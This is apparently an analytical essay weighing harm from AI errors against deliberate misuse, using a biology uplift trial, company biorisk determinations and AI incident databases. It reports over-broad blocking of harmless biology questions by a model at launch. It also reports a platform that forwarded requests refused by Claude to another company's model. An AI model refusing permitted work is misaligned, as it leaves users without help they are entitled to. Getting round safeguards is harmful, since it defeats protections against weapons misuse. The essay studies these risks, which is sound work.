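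The attackers in these cases used Anthropic's less capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra in September as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections, so this is evidence of what misuse could become, not of harm already done.

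Fraud, sexual images and cyberattacks show that the 2023 claim is wrong if it is extended to misuse in general. Losses in fraud complaints that mention AI are more than 100 times the largest possible total of known penalties against American lawyers who relied on invented cases. This comparison overstates the harm from misuse relative to errors, because no agency collects complaints from people who followed a chatbot's bad advice. Still, recorded harm does not justify calling misuse speculative and errors real.

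### The laboratory trial

Biological misuse is different because there is no documented attack to count. Researchers can only test whether a model would help someone who tried.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public test of this in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using AI. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

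The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with a success rate for people with models anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times that of the control group.

The models may still have helped people in the trial. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant either, and they got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

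The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With a true rate of 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These errors therefore gave some protection against misuse, much as unreliable text once made GPT-3 less useful to propagandists.

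Novices gain more from models when the task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast suggests that laboratory work was a major obstacle for participants in Hong and colleagues' trial.

That trial could overstate the risk because it left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It could also understate the risk, since it tested beginners using models from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating it as a worst case.

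### What companies report about newer models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It later judged that Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but did not cross its threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. In September 2026 it reached the same conclusion about the threshold for Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

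*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this judgement depends heavily on tests that need human experts. The newest automated test its reviewers knew of for the threshold dated from May, when Anthropic released an earlier model. In November Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability.

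There is also a little evidence from real use. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. It did not accuse them of intending harm or think the cases showed an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One platform that served such researchers forwarded to a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused, so one company's safeguards may simply send people elsewhere.

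### The argument from rare catastrophes

An unlikely harm can dominate a comparison of expected harm if it is large enough. Suppose a biological attack would kill 10 million people. The table shows how the comparison depends on the yearly chance of an attack that would not have happened without AI. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year | Chance of ten years without one |
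|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.999% |

If wrong answers kill 500 people a year, misuse is the greater risk in the first two rows and the smaller one in the third. A decade without an attack would barely help us choose between the rows, since such a decade is almost certain under each row.

People who think severe misuse dominates argue that we can't wait for a record of harm, because a society can learn from thousands of small errors but might not recover from one engineered pandemic. They can also point out that the danger is growing while companies become less sure of their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, which capable models could speed up. An attack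 doesn't have to be likely for this position to be right. If it would kill 10 million people, any annual chance above 1 in 20,000 means more expected deaths than the 500 from errors.

The opposing position is that nobody knows whether the chance is above or below 1 in 20,000. The best available trial does not establish whether models help. Suppose the chance without AI is 1 in 10,000 a year, and models multiply it by the same factor as they multiplied success on a typical task in Hong and colleagues' trial. The central estimate of 1.42 adds 420 expected deaths a year, and the interval runs from 260 fewer deaths to 1,620 more. Even this range is too narrow, because it treats a beginner's success in a laboratory as a measure of how likely an attack is and leaves out every model released since the trial.

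A second objection is that errors could cause catastrophes too. A military officer might rely on a model that wrongly reports an incoming missile attack, or a laboratory might follow a false answer about how to contain a virus. If we count a disaster that has never happened but has a probability of 1 in 10,000 against misuse, we have to count such disasters against inaccurate outputs as well, because including only the malicious ones would decide the ranking in advance.

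The second objection is the stronger of the two. Sparse data makes the estimates uncertain, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk, which would amount to treating it as zero. However, once rare disasters are counted for both inaccurate outputs and misuse, the possibility of catastrophe no longer shows that misuse is the greater risk. It is still a good reason to restrict the few AI abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, whichever risk is greater.

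Such restrictions also affect people with harmless questions, as happened when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a newer arrangement, which offers the same underlying model in two versions. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial research in either field can apply for access to Mythos.

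## What incident records and surveys show side by side

Most evidence on errors and on misuse comes from separate sources. Judges record invented citations, the FBI collects complaints about fraud, and AI companies report the influence operations they catch. Incident databases are among the few sources that allow a direct comparison, because they count reported cases of every kind. They contain far more cases of deliberate misuse than of misinformation, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the ranking depends on what counts as misuse and who collected the cases.

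### How the databases collect and label cases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the best-known databases. People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them and group them into incidents. Only 123 named contributors submitted 4,932 of the 5,866 reports it had received. The other database, which belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects news stories automatically and uses language models to select those that describe an incident.

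The OECD's method finds more cases but also produces more duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three individual cases remained.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the cases in the AI Incident Database. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model processes each case twice. It first summarises the reports and assigns a type of risk and a cause, including whether the harm was intentional. It then rates how severe the harm was in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The second step uses only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

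The labels for intent are more trustworthy than those for severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of eight language models on ten incidents, which two experts first classified independently and then discussed to agree on the right answers. All eight models matched those answers on cause, intent and timing more often than the experts had initially matched each other. On severity, the experts' initial agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so a model can rate severity as consistently as a human expert and still not be very reliable. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's.

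### More misuse than misinformation

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the tracker's counts as of 10 June 2026. The table compares them with an older set of labels that the AI Incident Database published.

| Type of risk | Older labels (988 incidents) | June 2026 (1,498 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 (29%) | 567 (38%) |
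| System failures and limitations | 261 (26%) | 314 (21%) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 (22%) | 243 (16%) |
| Misinformation | 109 (11%) | 196 (13%) |
| Privacy and security | 76 (8%) | 112 (7%) |
| All others | 40 (4%) | 66 (4%) |

In June 2026 there were almost three cases of misuse for every case of misinformation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents are now labelled intentional, compared with 42% under the older labels.

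The gap nearly disappears if one counts errors more broadly. The 196 cases of misinformation, all 314 system failures and the 42 cases of harmful interaction with AI, a category that includes over-reliance, add up to 552, against 567 for misuse. That total is too high for inaccurate outputs as defined here, because many system failures involve products such as self-driving cars that made no false statement. But 196 is probably too low, because the tracker gives each incident only one type, and some errors by language models will be among the system failures.

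Narayanan and Kapoor compared errors only with disinformation, and the older labels slightly favour them on that comparison, with 105 cases of false or misleading information and 84 of disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale. Most of the misuse cases, 193 of 283, were in the category for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also covers sexual deepfakes. The database, like the FBI's fraud figures, therefore contradicts the 2023 claim only if someone extends it to misuse in general.

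The result is similar for generative AI alone. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents by hand and found malicious use in 198 (40%) and hallucination in 56 (11%). An incident could have several causes. When someone filed invented citations in court, for example, the paper usually recorded both a hallucination and the user's failure to check it.

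Only 219 of those incidents involved systems that produce text. Hallucination was prominent among them, while malicious use was the most common cause for images, video and audio. Much of the apparent dominance of misuse therefore comes from deepfakes, a different technology from the chatbots Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about. Hallucination was also the most frequent cause of harm to people and organisations that used or built the system, while for everyone else it was malicious use or the undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI.

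Li and colleagues assumed the worst when they didn't know what had happened. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the advice was wrong, but they classified the case as though it was. This is a reasonable way to study possible harm, but it means some of the 499 incidents may not have harmed anyone.

The largest collection is in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which combined three databases and removed duplicates to get 9,001 incidents. Misuse accounted for 3,828, or 43%. The paper then compared incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to American investors, which was possible for only 1,901 incidents. In that subset, the share of misuse fell to 8%, while the share of system failures and related safety problems rose from 13% to 30%. The subset included an incident only if the organisation that supplied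 or used the AI system was a company listed in the United States, a condition that anonymous swindlers do not meet.

The same subset contains 169 "social system harms", about as many as cases of false or misleading information. Only 64 of the 169 involved disinformation or surveillance. Another 65 were damage to the information ecosystem, which the MIT tracker counts as misinformation, and 40 were concentration of power. On the narrower comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor made, errors are well ahead in this subset, partly because it leaves out most of the people who spread disinformation.

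Company filings give another picture of AI risk, with a lot about faulty products and almost nothing about propaganda. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms. Investors care about what a harm costs the company, and disinformation usually harms the public instead.

### How severe the cases are

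Incident counts don't show how serious each incident was, so severity ratings ought to help. Giudici and colleagues break down the tracker's ratings by type of harm, not by intent, so their results give only indirect evidence on whether misuse is worse. They calculate a score that rises as more incidents receive high ratings. For direct harm, the score is highest for malicious content (0.36), followed by civil rights (0.32), privacy and financial harm (both 0.31), and physical harm and harm to democracy (both 0.27).

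These scores are weak evidence that misuse cases are often rated as serious. The "malicious content" category also covers toxic content, which a chatbot can produce without anyone intending it. A low score for physical harm reflects how few AI incidents injure anyone, not how mild the injuries are. Even for financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1, meaning negligible harm, and only ten received the highest rating.

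Adding up the ratings for misuse or for errors would also be wrong without a way to compare categories. Mylius does not claim that a given level means the same thing in each category, so a 4 for privacy may be much less serious than a 4 for physical harm.

Giudici and colleagues' main result is easy to misread for a similar reason. It comes from a second index, which measures how heavily the ratings cluster on a few levels. Environmental and infrastructure harms rank highest on it, and the researchers suggest that this may help to set priorities, but the environmental ratings cluster on "negligible". An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that only one incident had scored above that level for direct environmental damage. Malicious content, which had the highest severity score, ranks last on the second index. The researchers do caution that a high value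 on this index does not by itself mean greater severity.

### Why the counts cannot settle the question

The AI Incident Database counts each entry once, whatever its size. The strike on the school in Minab, in which the role of AI remains disputed, is one entry, and so is a scam in which someone used an AI-made picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee. A single error that a chatbot repeated to a million people could also be one entry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, since nobody has agreed whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

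The number of entries in an incident database can be far smaller than the number of instances they describe. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. A language model estimated that these entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 separate instances. Two entries about general patterns accounted for nearly all of them.

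Many harms never enter incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps a harm must pass to be included. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as a cause, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. Differences at each step compound. If, for example, 80% of deepfake scams passed each step but only 50% of harmful wrong answers did, the database would contain about 262 of every 1,000 scams and 16 of every 1,000 wrong answers.

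Those percentages are invented, but other records confirm that the gaps are large and uneven. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, including 27 on scams and impersonation and 19 on errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records. Damien Charlotin's database has 435 court cases from the second quarter of 2026, about 23 times the number of entries on errors in formal records. The FBI received about 5,600 AI-related complaints a quarter in 2025, more than 200 times the number of scam entries. The periods and countries don't match exactly, and some of the complaints merely mention AI, but the AI Incident Database seems to miss a much larger share of fraud than of invented citations.

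That does not mean it misses more misuse than error overall, since no list like Charlotin's covers patients who followed bad advice at home. The most successful covert operation and the most convincing wrong answer are both likely to be missing, because nobody noticed them.

Which incidents get recorded depends on journalists and editors. After seeing reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched local news there for earlier cases. Of the 25 entries on political influence in that three-month batch, 14 are about Kosovo. Without them there would be 11, fewer than the 19 on errors in formal records. Two of the 11 are really errors, in which chatbots mistook genuine images of the Iran war for something else. One editor's research was therefore enough to change which risk looked more common. Atherton describes the groups as editorial, not as a measure of frequency.

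Public interest in AI also affects the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that more attention brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. Its best guess is that growing underreporting is the larger effect. OECD (2025) data partly fit this, since incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news even though they seemed to be getting more media attention.

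Finally, the databases cover far more than language models. Mylius told TIME that grouping different technologies without a clear structure makes patterns very difficult to see. The choice of systems also affects which problem appears most common. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) examined 133 incidents in systems that organisations had put into regular use and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, but it describes misuse as the most common threat from generative AI.

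### Whether misuse will overtake errors

The best argument for worrying more about misuse in future is that models are becoming more capable. More capable models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the harm from inaccurate outputs, but they are also more useful to scammers and hackers, which should increase the harm from misuse. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right in 2023 that inaccuracy was the greater risk, misuse would eventually overtake it.

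The tracker's data appear to support this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share. Over the same period, the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell.

Between the two sets of labels in the table, system failures fell from 26% to 21% of incidents, but their number rose from 261 to 314. Their share fell only because the number of misuse cases doubled. Some of the new entries describe older events, so even the counts don't exactly measure the change from one year to the next.

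The decline is also in the wrong category for this argument, because false answers from chatbots mostly belong under misinformation. That category's share rose slightly, from 11% to 13%, and its number of cases grew by 80%, compared with 52% for the whole database. A change in labelling could explain a difference of two percentage points, so this is hardly proof that errors are becoming more important. But the tracker provides no evidence that inaccurate outputs are declining.

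Tests of newer models leave little doubt that errors per answer are falling, and the number of court cases recorded by Charlotin also fell during 2026. But total harm also depends on how much people use the models. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate error rates from usage for conversations in which Americans sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's figures on how its models respond with estimates of how many people use chatbots.

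| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a response | 60% | 33% |

The chatbots became much safer per conversation, but the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds because use tripled. This example shows how the first half of the argument can fail, though the estimates are rough. They assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and the researchers' model gives only a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew. The bad responses are also not necessarily false statements, and nobody knows how many led to an injury.

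The second half is harder to test. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not establish a trend in harm per use for either. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attacks go unreported. If successful scams double in a year, criminals may have made twice as many attempts with equally effective tools, or the same number with tools that work twice as well.

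The rise in recorded misuse also coincides with a change in technology. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of the total. The tracker is therefore better evidence that cheap deepfakes increased fraud than that better language models did. Anthropic's reports of attackers who used Claude to break into computer systems support the argument about language models more directly. The older labels put at most six of the 988 incidents under cyberattacks and weapons, so the database had barely begun to record this kind of misuse.

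Whether misuse keeps growing also depends on safeguards and on how well people defend themselves, and model capability doesn't determine either. The trend argument gives good reason to expect misuse to become a larger part of the problem, but it doesn't establish that misuse already does more harm than errors, or that the harm from errors will decline.

### What surveys can add

Opinion surveys can cover both risks in the same terms, which avoids some of the problems with incident counts. However, surveys such as the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of the American public and AI experts measure worry, not harm. People learn about AI from much the same news stories that fill the databases, so a frightening deepfake can raise both the number of recorded incidents and the level of concern. If a survey and a database both point to misuse as the greater risk, they are not independent evidence.

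Experts may have better information, but they also lack a total. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk. Among the 19 from industry and commerce, ten said it was easy or very easy to know which AI harms have the greatest impact, and six said it was hard or very hard. The sample is tiny, but it is striking that so many were confident when nobody has measured the harms on a common scale.

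The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, covers both inaccurate outputs and deliberate misuse, and treats neither as merely hypothetical. Mengesha and colleagues cite it as evidence that malfunctions, systemic disruptions and malicious use all continue to cause documented harm. That is a sensible reading of the record, but it doesn't establish which of the three causes the most harm.

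A survey could measure harm by asking people what has happened to them instead of what worries them, as surveys of crime victims do. Researchers could ask a large random sample of people whether, in the past year, they had lost money or been hurt after acting on an AI answer that turned out to be wrong. They could also ask whether anyone had used AI to defraud, threaten or impersonate them, and what harm it had done. This would count small losses that journalists never hear about and measure both risks on the same scale in the same population. It would still miss people who never discovered the error or the deception, and it could not measure the risk of disasters that have not happened yet.
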